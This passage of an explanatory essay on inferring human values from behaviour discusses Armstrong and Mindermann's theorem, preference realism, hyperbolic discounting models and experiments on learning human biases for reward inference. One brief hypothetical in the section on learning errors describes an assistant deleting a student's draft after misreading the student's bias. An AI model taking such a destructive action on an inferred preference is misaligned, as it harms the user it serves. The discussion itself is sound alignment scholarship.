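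Armstrong answered that making a remark is also behavior, and an observer has to decide whether the remark is true. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the smoker values abstaining. If nine in ten smokers who value abstaining would tell a sister that they want to stop, and three in ten contented smokers would say the same to avoid an argument, then hearing it raises the odds to three to one. If nine in ten contented smokers would say it too, the odds stay even. To measure those proportions, a researcher would need a group of smokers whose values were already known.

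Treating speech as evidence of values means assuming that the speaker is sincere and knows herself well. Survey answers can change with the order of the questions, which gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann add that people partly fail to see their own biases. Asking people directly which of their choices were mistakes depends on the same assumptions.

Historians make comparable assumptions about witnesses, however, and history is not usually thought to rest on a theory of the good. An observer can check what the smoker says about the weather or the bus timetable. If she turns out to be honest and accurate, the observer can reasonably extend some of that trust to what she says about herself. This is riskier than usual, because no one can check directly whether she really wants to stop. But the premise is about her reliability, and it could be false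 like any other claim about a person.

### Looking inside the head

Researchers can study the processes that produce a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could be holding, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and show the cards) or fold (give up the hand), and she calls.

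She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and think that letting him win a big hand will put him in a good mood for later. What she does depends on both her aim and her belief:

| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob | Fold | Call |

Armstrong's earlier *Poker example* points out that her call limits the possible combinations of belief and desire but doesn't determine either one. The paper then supposes that an observer can read the procedure in her head. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. She makes the same call in both versions, but she seems to be playing for money in the first and trying to lose in the second.

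This reading requires the observer to know that a quantity in Alice's head is her estimate of her chance of winning, but quantities in the brain are not labelled. Philosophers call this the symbol-grounding problem, the question of what makes an internal symbol stand for one thing and not another. Suppose the observer finds an unlabelled quantity that falls as Bob grows more confident, and sees that Alice calls when it is low. It could be her estimate that she will win, in which case she takes his confidence seriously and wants to lose. It could equally be her estimate that *Bob* will win, in which case she thinks his confidence is a bluff and wants his money.

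More observation can help here. When Bob turns over his cards, the quantity should indicate surprise in one direction or the other, revealing which outcome it had been predicting. Armstrong is fairly optimistic about this sort of work. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, he suggests that brain imaging can partly bridge the gap between symbols and their meanings by showing how the brain handles particular concepts. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that people's internal models contain identifiable "proto-preferences", judgments that one imagined situation is better than another. These are meant to be the raw material of preferences, regardless of how observers identify them.

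*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* is more doubtful, arguing that a system trained only to predict people need not represent their values at all. Values belong to a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and training for accurate prediction will push the system towards lower-level detail.

Even complete success might not settle the smoker's case. In her internal model, the cigarette may rank higher at nine in the evening, and never smoking again may rank higher on Sunday morning. A scanner could in principle detect both judgments, but the observer would need some further reason to call one her value and the other a symptom of craving.

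### Whether preferences are there to find

Hoping to find values in the head makes most sense if values are real features of people. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that they are. Some economists treat a preference as shorthand for a pattern of choices. Dietrich and List reply that our best theories of decision-making refer to preferences and beliefs, and that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. They conclude that economists should believe in preferences as physicists believe in electrons. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who goes further and counts preferences, like tables and chairs, among the familiar things of common sense.

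They use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home chooses the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large one is gone, the same guest chooses the small one. No fixed ranking of the three apples produces both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company. The choices fit all of these explanations, but on this view there may still be a fact about which is correct. The explanations involve different processes in the guest's mind and predict different answers to a sincere question, so more kinds of evidence could favour one of them.

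This is a good answer to anyone who infers from Theorem 1 that values are unreal, because there can be facts that the evidence doesn't settle. It is less useful for separating values from biases. Economists usually define a preference as a ranking that reflects everything influencing a person's choices except their beliefs and the options they have. Those influences include cravings, so the smoker could have a preference that is a real mental state and ranks smoking first, and this would not settle whether smoking is a lapse.

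The realist also faces a difficulty about what makes a mental state a preference. Dietrich and List rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so a preference is whatever plays the role of motivating action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about states defined in this way reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, the realist cannot use the role alone to distinguish two decompositions that produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and must rely on differences in inner process and experience.

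In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong rejects the realist picture and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation of that person, which people make for a purpose. Humans make these interpretations easily and in similar ways because evolution equipped them to use their own minds as models of others. Armstrong argues that a very capable AI without that equipment could watch all the world's video feeds, predict people perfectly, and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong."

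A commenter called Veedrac found this hard to accept. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thought anyone who denied that preference would be factually mistaken. One temperature scale can give hotter things larger numbers and another can give them smaller ones, and simplicity hardly favours either. Soup is still hotter than ice whichever scale we use. Similarly, it may be a fact that agony is worse for a person than happiness, even if many reward functions describe that person equally well. Armstrong replied that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which is enough for his purposes, and the two did not reach agreement.

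The temperature comparison seems right for agony. It is hard to believe that fully understanding someone's suffering would leave open whether they minded it. The comparison helps less with the smoker, because how the craving feels and how she feels about it on Sunday are the same on both accounts of her.

### Interpretation and charity

Realists still need a method for finding out which preferences somebody has, and the methods people use start by assuming rationality. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts and shows how much an observer can infer under this assumption. Someone who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer knows that he hates anchovies, the second explanation becomes more likely. An observer can also infer some values from others,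 which is why we can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom.

In this model, an outcome's value is what it is worth in itself plus the value of how it changes the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam rates catching the flu at −10 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 1 to 0.4, so the vaccine is worth 0.6 to her even if she gets nothing out of the injection itself. An observer can also work backward and infer from her visit to the clinic that she wants to avoid the flu.

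These inferences assume that people value the means to their ends. If the smoker cares about her health, knows the risks and smokes anyway, the model has to either treat her smoking as a failure to act on her values or revise its estimate of those values, and the assumption does not determine which. De Font-Reaulx leaves a related question open. If someone smokes only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, should an AI help them get what they want, or what they would want if they knew better?

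Donald Davidson held that nobody can interpret another person without assuming that they are largely rational and have largely true beliefs, an assumption known as the principle of charity. On his view, an interpreter who finds a speaker absurdly wrong about nearly everything should conclude that the interpretation has failed. Dietrich and List rely on the same principle. They set aside the idea that the dinner guest is simply irrational, calling it a bad explanation because it is uncharitable.

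In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter far more evidence than a record of behaviour. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him under other conditions. The task is to work out what Karl believes and desires. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the interpreter may not assume anything about Karl's mental life or what his words mean.

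Even with all this, Lewis needs principles that connect the physical facts to the mental ones. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his movements, so that if his arm goes up, he has some reason to raise it. They should fit the assumption that he is generally truthful. They should also be roughly the ones we would have in his place, given his experiences and a shared set of basic values.

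That last principle easily rules out most of the decompositions that simplicity could not, since none of us, in the donor's place, would want sick children to stay sick. But it settles the contested cases by relying on the interpreter's own values. An interpreter who feels a special obligation to a named child will find the donor's two gifts reasonable, while one who thinks all children count equally will find a bias. Lewis hoped that the full set of principles would leave no serious ambiguity, and thought that if two quite different interpretations passed every test, philosophers must have missed a principle. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition, going back to W. V. Quine, on which there is never one uniquely correct account of what a person means and believes.

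Daniel Dennett's intentional stance assumes rationality as part of its method. We treat something as a rational agent, work out the beliefs and desires it *ought* to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. The stance is justified by how well it predicts. But as *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* notes, a good way to predict the smoker's behavior is not the same as a good account of which of her desires to satisfy.

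#### One mechanism, two sets of preferences

Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, gives a reason to doubt that complete knowledge of the mechanism would make charity unnecessary, though these philosophers might be wrong about what interpretation requires. Suppose you are choosing between eggplant and Xi'an noodles and lean slightly towards the eggplant. Then you notice that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which you like less than the Xi'an kind. You don't order them, but seeing them draws you towards the Xi'an noodles. Experiments have found this kind of reversal in many settings, and it looks irrational, because an option you will reject should not change your ranking of the other two.

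One model explains the reversal by assuming that you have stable, consistent preferences but can only consult them by taking noisy samples. The Lanzhou noodles help you estimate how much you like the Xi'an noodles, which must be rather good if they easily beat a random alternative. You make the best choice you can with limited access to your own preferences.

A second model uses the same mathematics, with the same inputs and outputs, but identifies your preferences with your disposition to draw those samples. Aronowitz compares this to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from the curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve. Similarly, your choices need not reveal a hidden ranking. On this model your choices always reflect your preferences, but the preferences change with the menu of options.

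The two models differ on what counts as a mistake. If a hidden ranking puts eggplant first, ordering the noodles was an error, though a reasonable one, but if your preferences are your dispositions, you ordered what you preferred. Both models describe the same procedure and differ only in which part of it is labeled "preferences", whereas the rival accounts of Alice posit different procedures in her head.

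Aronowitz considers several ways of choosing between the two models. Ideal decision theory does not help, because it treats a perfectly rational agent as a function from situations to choices, without describing its inner parts. Choosing the model that makes people look more rational would require weighing consistent preferences against choices that reflect preferences, and would assume part of what researchers are trying to find out. Brain data showing a neat ranking of meals might count against the second model, but the first doesn't require such a ranking, since an ordering can exist in the brain without anything that looks like a list. Simplicity helps at the extremes. A hidden ranking would be the simpler explanation if someone's choices were almost perfectly consistent, and the dispositions would be simpler if the choices were very erratic. Most people seem to be somewhere in between.

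Aronowitz hopes the choice is possible and does not claim to have proved otherwise. But Aronowitz suggests that researchers need additional constraints, on things like efficiency and partial coherence, and that these will be partly normative. The result is narrower than Theorem 1 but in one way more troubling, because more evidence about the mechanism would not obviously help.

### What "normative" means here

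In these debates, "normative assumption" has at least three meanings. The first is any premise that does not come from observed behaviour. "She is telling her sister the truth" counts in this sense, although it is a claim about one conversation and contains no standard. The second is a standard of rationality, such as "a rejected option should not change how someone ranks the others". The third is a moral verdict, such as "a named child matters no more than an unnamed one".

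Armstrong and Mindermann call their assumptions normative because the assumptions express beliefs about which reward functions are likelier and about what counts as approximately rational. But only the second kind of belief is about standards. How likely someone is to value smoking is a question about people, like how likely they are to be left-handed.

The same ambiguity affects their comparison with David Hume, in which behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the comparison more forcefully. A person who chooses one answer over another may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what an AI system does later. Spizzirri argues that no further behavioural data can resolve this, because what someone chose and what they ought to choose are logically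 distinct. But every item on that list is a fact about the person, so inferring her reasons from her choice goes from one "is" to another. That inference is uncertain in the same way as a palaeontologist's inference from fossils to behaviour.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" arises after an observer has inferred the smoker's values. Even if the observer knew for certain that she values abstaining, it would not follow that a shopping assistant ought to leave the cigarettes off her order. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that helpers should serve what people value over what they crave. The premise would be necessary even if behaviour revealed values perfectly, so Theorem 1 has no bearing on it.

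One defense of the comparison with Hume is that his point is an instance of a more general one, that no conclusion follows from premises that aren't about its subject. This is true, but it applies equally to inferences from fossils. The other defense is to accept Armstrong's view that there is no fact about which preferences a person has, only interpretations that people adopt to decide what to satisfy. Choosing a decomposition would then partly be deciding what to serve, and the comparison would fit much better. But that is a view about the nature of preferences, and the theorem is equally compatible with realism about them.

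Theorem 1 and the simplicity results therefore support the weakest of the three claims, that an observer needs some premise beyond the policy itself. Often an ordinary psychological premise is enough, and evidence from outside the policy may support it. The claim that the observer needs standards of rationality rests on philosophical arguments like those of Davidson, Lewis and Aronowitz. The case for it is strong where people have all the evidence about behaviour and mechanism and still disagree about which part of a person to call their values. The theorem does not show that an observer needs to make a moral judgement to find out what somebody values.

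Whether the donor cares more about one named child than about eight unnamed ones is a fact about him, though it may be hard to establish. But even complete knowledge of his mind would not settle whether he is mistaken to think the named child has the stronger claim on him, because that is a moral question.

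## Building in a model of human error

An observer who needs an assumption about the planner that can't be inferred from behaviour could base it on the systematic errors that psychologists have documented. The observer builds these errors into the planner, predicts what a person who makes them would do under each possible reward function, and gives most credence to the reward functions that fit what the person did.

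This takes more effort than assuming that people choose rationally apart from random noise, and the simpler assumption often works well. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers applied a method based on it to 110 million Google Maps trips, inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Travellers make mistakes too, but few take the same bad road every day against their own wishes. The smoker may be acting against their own wishes every evening, and the simpler method cannot account for that.

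### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues gave their planner two errors, impatience and false belief. For impatience they used hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything d steps in the future by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1 and time in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so from a month away the person would rather wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind. A discount of a constant percentage per day never causes this, because it always gives the same answer for two payments a day apart.

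Suppose the smoker's after-dinner cigarette is worth 6 to her, abstaining is worth 10 but she feels the benefit one step later, and k is 1. At breakfast the cigarette is ten steps away. It counts for 6/11, or 0.55, and abstaining counts for 10/12, or 0.83, so she throws the packet away, sincerely intending not to smoke. After dinner the cigarette counts for 6 and abstaining for 5, so she borrows one from a neighbour. The tempted planner described earlier needed a special rule for cravings, but here the single parameter k produces both the resolution and the lapse.

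What she does in between depends on what she expects of herself. A naive person expects to go on seeing things as they look now, so at breakfast the naive smoker is sure that she will abstain tonight. A sophisticated person knows that a cigarette looks different at close range and plans around it, perhaps by having dinner with people who don't smoke. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action a in situation s, seen from d steps ahead, as

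EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU of the next action, at delay d + 1

where U is the undiscounted reward. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict that next action. The naive planner predicts whatever would look best from delay d + 1, and the sophisticated planner predicts whatever will look best at delay 0, which is the delay at which everybody actually acts.

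In their example, a person walks through a grid of streets looking for lunch. The options are a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be enjoyable at first and disappointing afterwards. Suppose a donut gives 6 and then −2, for a total of 4, the cafe gives 3 and then 7, for a total of 10, and k is again 1.

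| Where the walker is | Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nearest donut shop | 4 | 0.87 |
| Starting point | Cafe, by the direct route | 7 | 1.15 |
| Starting point | Cafe, by a detour | 9 | 0.94 |
| Outside the other donut shop, on the direct route | Donut | 0 | 5.00 |
| Outside the other donut shop, on the direct route | Cafe | 2 | 2.75 |

A naive walker sets out for the cafe by the direct route but stops at a donut shop on the way. A sophisticated walker foresees giving in to this temptation and takes a detour to the cafe. Both walks look odd if we ignore temptation, because someone who had wanted a donut all along would have gone to a nearer donut shop, and someone who simply wanted the cafe would have taken the direct route.

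Walkers can also be wrong about the world. Evans and colleagues represent a walker's beliefs as probabilities, which the walker updates after seeing more. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for the detour is that the walker wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe.

An observer who does not know what sort of walker this is has to infer everything at once. Each candidate walker θ is a combination of beliefs, a reward for each restaurant, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value of k, and a noise setting that works like β in the Boltzmann formula. Bayes' rule then gives

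P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The prior P(θ) is uniform over a fixed range for each parameter, and a program works through the combinations. Different combinations can explain the same behavior. A walker who starts towards the cafe and ends up with a donut is either very erratic or naive. A naive walker must value the cafe enough more than the donut to set out for it, but not so much more that the donut would have been easy to resist.

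The indifferent and reversed planners that make the problem unsolvable in general don't arise here, because the candidates don't include them. No setting of k or of the noise produces a walker who seeks out the lunch they like least.

### Who decides what the walker wanted

In one test, the observer sees the same walker go to the donut shop on two days and take the detour to the cafe on a third. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as a mistake. The model with discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe, and this probability rises if the observer starts out believing that very erratic walkers are rare.

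There was no real walker, so nobody could check the answer. Evans and colleagues instead showed the three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) also said that the walker preferred the cafe. Tossing a coin could easily have produced that split. The share of people who give an answer also differs from one observer's confidence in it, so the closeness of 54 and 59 doesn't mean much.

Evans and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence that people reason this way. In one, they told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips to the cafe. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation on the direct route or took the detour to avoid it. In another, 71 people saw a single walk with no background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation,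 and the model also ranked those explanations higher.

So the method can reproduce what observers say about simple, familiar behaviour. Evans and colleagues chose that standard because people are good at reading each other in everyday situations, which is reasonable for a choice about where to eat lunch. But the standard counts an inference as correct when it matches observers' judgments, and observers bring their own views to those judgments. Some of the 27 observers may have thought of donuts as something people regret eating, and might have answered differently if the walker had avoided a salad shop. Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative to human judgments as one of two priorities for further work.

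The discounting formula also includes a normative assumption that the undiscounted reward is what the person prefers and that k is a flaw in how the person pursues it. Someone could keep the same mathematics but say that the discounted values *are* the person's preferences, which change with distance from the reward, much as preferences change with the menu in the second of Aronowitz's noodle models. On that reading, the cigarette is worth more to the smoker after dinner than at breakfast, and neither assessment is a mistake. Experiments on impatience can measure k very accurately without supporting one description over the other.

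The donor's case is similar. A psychologist could show him dozens of appeals, varying the names, photographs and numbers of children, and estimate how much a name multiplies what he gives per child, but the multiplier would fit both decompositions of his behavior equally well. An effect appears in a textbook as a *bias* only after somebody has compared it with a standard, such as consistency over time or equal weight for every child. Observers who use the textbook's list of errors therefore also adopt its standards.

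### Learning the errors instead of listing them

No list of known errors is likely to be complete. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 blog post that modelling people's errors is the hard part of working out what they want. An observer with a full record of what a person would do in every situation, and with unlimited computing power, would still need an account of how the person's behaviour falls short of their values. Machine learning normally picks the model that predicts best. That is the right standard for a program meant to imitate someone, mistakes included, but it gives no guidance for one meant to do better than the person, judged by that person's own values.

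*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests whether a program can learn people's errors from data. Its example is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer that can explain errors only as impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A helpful assistant that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

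*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) replaces a list of errors with a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. In principle, the network could learn many different planners. An unrestricted planner would make the rewards impossible to recover, so the paper assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. This stops the planner from varying arbitrarily between tasks, but a planner that always minimizes reward satisfies the assumption as well as one that always maximizes it. The paper therefore also assumes either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the demonstrator's rewards on some of the tasks.

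The tasks were mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Of the simulated demonstrators, one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naively, one sophisticatedly), one could see only a few steps ahead, and one was overconfident and another underconfident about where its moves would take it. Each also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve. After inferring the rewards, the program used them to plan as well as it could, and Shah and colleagues recorded what share of the possible true reward its plans earned.

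When some rewards were known, the network learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with their rewards and then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. When none were known, it first trained on simulated, perfectly rational agents, inferred rewards as if the demonstrators were rational too, and then adjusted the planner and rewards together until they fitted the demonstrators' behaviour. The table below gives averages over the twelve demonstrators. Its last column shows how often the program correctly predicted the demonstrator's next move after the walls had changed.

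| Method | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% | 59% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 80% | 59% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a rational start | 86% | 61% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 3% | 69% |
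| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 72% | 24% |

(Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting planner and rewards in turn, which earned 85% with the rational start and −4% without it. Their text credits the joint method with a figure that their table lists under the alternating one, so the columns may be mislabelled, but on either reading the result is about 85% with the start and about nothing without it.)

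The method without the rational start predicted the moves of all twelve demonstrators better than any other method did, but with the rewards it learned, it earned only 2.6% of the possible reward for each of them, whatever their biases. This suggests that the planner had learned to reproduce the behaviour while the rewards stayed close to their starting values, much as in the indifferent decomposition. Christiano's argument would lead one to expect this result. The exact planner made the worst predictions in the table, yet it earned over 96% of the possible reward for five of the six demonstrators without noise. Its average was low mostly because of the noisy demonstrators, for two of whom it earned under 9%.

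Learning the errors therefore helped, but without noise, assuming rationality and planning exactly did even better. On optimal demonstrators, switching from exact planning to a neural network lowered performance by about ten percentage points, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning biases. They suspect that in mazes like these, an observer who assumes optimality will still find the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually gets there. Many human errors are similar, such as when a driver takes a bad route but still arrives at work, whereas the smoker, on her sister's account, never reaches her goal.

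Assuming near-optimality also decides her case before any learning starts. The method would first look for rewards that explain her evenings as rational choices, and a high reward for smoking explains them perfectly, so the later adjustment would have nothing to correct. Only other behaviour that no reward can explain, like the walker's swerve into the more distant donut shop, would move the planner away from rationality.

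### The cost of a wrong error model

Researchers have mostly studied wrong models of human error in simulation. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why. Testing an inference method on real people requires knowing their true reward functions, which experimenters would have to infer from what people do or say. If the experimenters had a mistaken theory of people's errors, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

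Chan and colleagues generated errors systematically by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)), summing over next situations s′

The value of a situation is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected sum of reward now and discounted value later. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann choice models a person who chooses noisily. Changing the probabilities P can model an optimist, a pessimist or someone who overestimates their control over events. Changing how the person experiences the reward r can model someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains, and lowering γ models someone short-sighted.

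They then let an observer with perfect statistical technique watch these people in small random environments and work out which of 64 reward functions each person had. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. Assuming the right type of error, even at the wrong strength, often gave much better results than the Boltzmann model. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than assuming there was none.

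The smoker example shows why the type of bias matters more than its strength. Suppose an observer knows that the cigarette is worth 6 to her and sees both her breakfast resolution and her after-dinner lapse. If k is 1, the resolution implies that abstaining is worth more than about 6.5, and the lapse implies that it is worth less than 12. If k is 0.1, abstaining must be worth between about 6.3 and 6.6. The two ranges differ a good deal, but in both, abstaining is worth more than smoking. An observer who allows no discounting has to disregard either the resolution or the lapse.

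An error that the observer understands can even be useful. For all but one type of error, Chan and colleagues found some strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about their rewards than a rational person's did. In a simulated motorway merge, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged and stayed in lane however much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer learned about half of what there was to learn about their reward function. The smoker's behaviour is informative in the same way, because a rational abstainer's behaviour would have shown the observer only that abstaining was worth more than 6.

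All of this assumes a fixed standard for what counts as an error. In these simulations, a rational person discounts the future at the rate the environment specifies, and anyone less patient is short-sighted. The designer of a simulation can stipulate the right amount of patience, but when a real person cares more about the next ten years than about the thirty after that, whether this is an error is part of what we wanted to find out.

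Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate an error model has to be. We will never have a perfect model of anyone, so the approach is unreliable if a slightly wrong model can produce a completely wrong reward function.

In the worst case, a slightly wrong model of a person can lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues proved this for people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press an accelerator. For any assumed model and any record of actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like in every situation, for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, and whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person has a bias at each recorded action. Each bias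 covers such a narrow range that it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but the observer has recorded only the actions these biases affect. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since the biases would have to match whatever the observer happened to record.

Their positive result is a bound. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the observer's estimate of them, then on average

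‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are the same. Halving the model's error, measured this way, halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, although the simulated biases they tested behaved as the bound predicts.

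Hong and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten volunteers, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to copy this behaviour, then inferred the position of the pad using assumed models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the copy of the players. The closer the assumed model was to the players, the closer the estimate was to the real pad.

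The bound assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best, so it sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about. It also depends on the model's error at the true reward function, which the observer does not know. In the earlier example, a Boltzmann model given the smoker's true preference for abstaining predicted that she would smoke on only 27% of days. If she smokes every evening, its KL error is large, about 1.3. Given the wrong rewards, the same model can predict her almost perfectly, and the observer sees only that the predictions are good. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could draw catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

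### Tasks with known answers

Hong and colleagues could check their estimates because they had placed the landing pad themselves. Work from 2025 and 2026 also mostly relies on knowing something about the person's rewards or errors from the start.

*Supervised Reward Inference* drops the planner. It trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, some demonstrators reached for a point other than the target, up to its mirror image on the other side of the workspace, and the network learned to correct for the displacement. In a task that required picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the demonstrators only reached towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still covered about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained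 on the true ones. On the mazes of Shah and colleagues, the method matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for every type of demonstrator.

A demonstrator who reaches for the mirror image of the target resembles the contrary planner, which a preference for simpler explanations could not rule out. Known rewards do rule it out, because the training examples include the targets. This method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, and it takes the correct answers from the simulator, which assigned the rewards. For the smoker, the training set would have to contain smokers whose values somebody had already established. With unlimited data, the network's estimate approaches the average reward among the people in the training set who behaved as she does. If six in ten of them valued abstaining at 1 and smoking at −1, and the others the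 reverse, the network would score abstaining at 0.2 for her.

Researchers could study some real people whose rewards are known by paying them to reach a target in a laboratory. The results would carry over to cigarettes only if people make the same mistakes in both settings. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption even in their own work, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

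*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* holds the rewards fixed and infers the errors. A simulated driver plans a route while attending to only some of the objects on the road. There is a small penalty for attending to an object and sometimes a large one for overlooking it. Each driver also has a tendency to notice or ignore certain things, such as ice. The method estimates these tendencies from how the car moves. In a small grid world, it estimated the tendencies for ice and traffic cones well but those for parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers with a tendency to ignore parked cars mostly attended to them anyway. A bias that could do great harm may therefore have little effect on ordinary behaviour.

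The same work shows that bias and value are sometimes distinguishable in practice. The researchers simulated a driver who ignored ice, then fitted a conventional model that assumed the driver saw everything but might have an unknown liking for ice. The fitted driver moved more erratically than the original, largely avoided one of the two icy patches that the original drove over, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. No liking for ice that the model allowed could reproduce the behavior of a driver who failed to notice it. The researchers could make this comparison because they assumed the driver's real rewards (reaching the goal and not crashing) and a fixed list of possible tendencies. They built the correct answers into the simulated drivers and have yet to test human ones. Hardly anyone would dispute that drivers want to avoid crashing, but there is no equally safe assumption about what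 the smoker wants after dinner.

Another approach is to assume that people make smaller errors as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as by trying different types of film. One version assumes only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the person's favourite by copying their latest choice, but can learn nothing reliable about how the other options compare. Under this assumption, someone who always watches thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like every kind of film equally.

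A stronger version assumes that the person's estimates of their own rewards become accurate and that they choose by the Boltzmann formula. Once β is fixed, we can then infer the whole reward function from the proportions of their choices. If β is 1 and the person eventually watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, thrillers score ln 2, or about 0.7, above comedies, and comedies score ln 3, or about 1.1, above dramas. These results are theorems that assume the person has true rewards. The assumption that people's estimates become accurate suits films better than addictions, since it implies that a woman who has smoked for twenty years must know by now what is best for her.

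The confirmation-bias study, *From Observation to Intervention*, bases the inference on objective payoffs. Its simulated users choose repeatedly between options that pay out at fixed rates, like slot machines, and a biased user misperceives the results. If a machine pays out 40% of the time and the user notices every win but mistakes half of the losses for wins, the user perceives a payout rate of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. This user behaves exactly like an accurate user at a machine that pays out 70% of the time.

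Confirmation bias is easier to detect than a fixed misperception like this one, because the user discounts bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. If the observer makes a favourite option fail every time, an accurate user soon gives it up and a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, an observer could have told the two apart about 95% of the time after 16 forced failures in a row. Reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds when users remained free to choose something else. The test depends on knowing in advance that the bias takes this form. Forced failures can't distinguish an accurate user from one who overlooks some wins but never imagines one, because both see the same failures.

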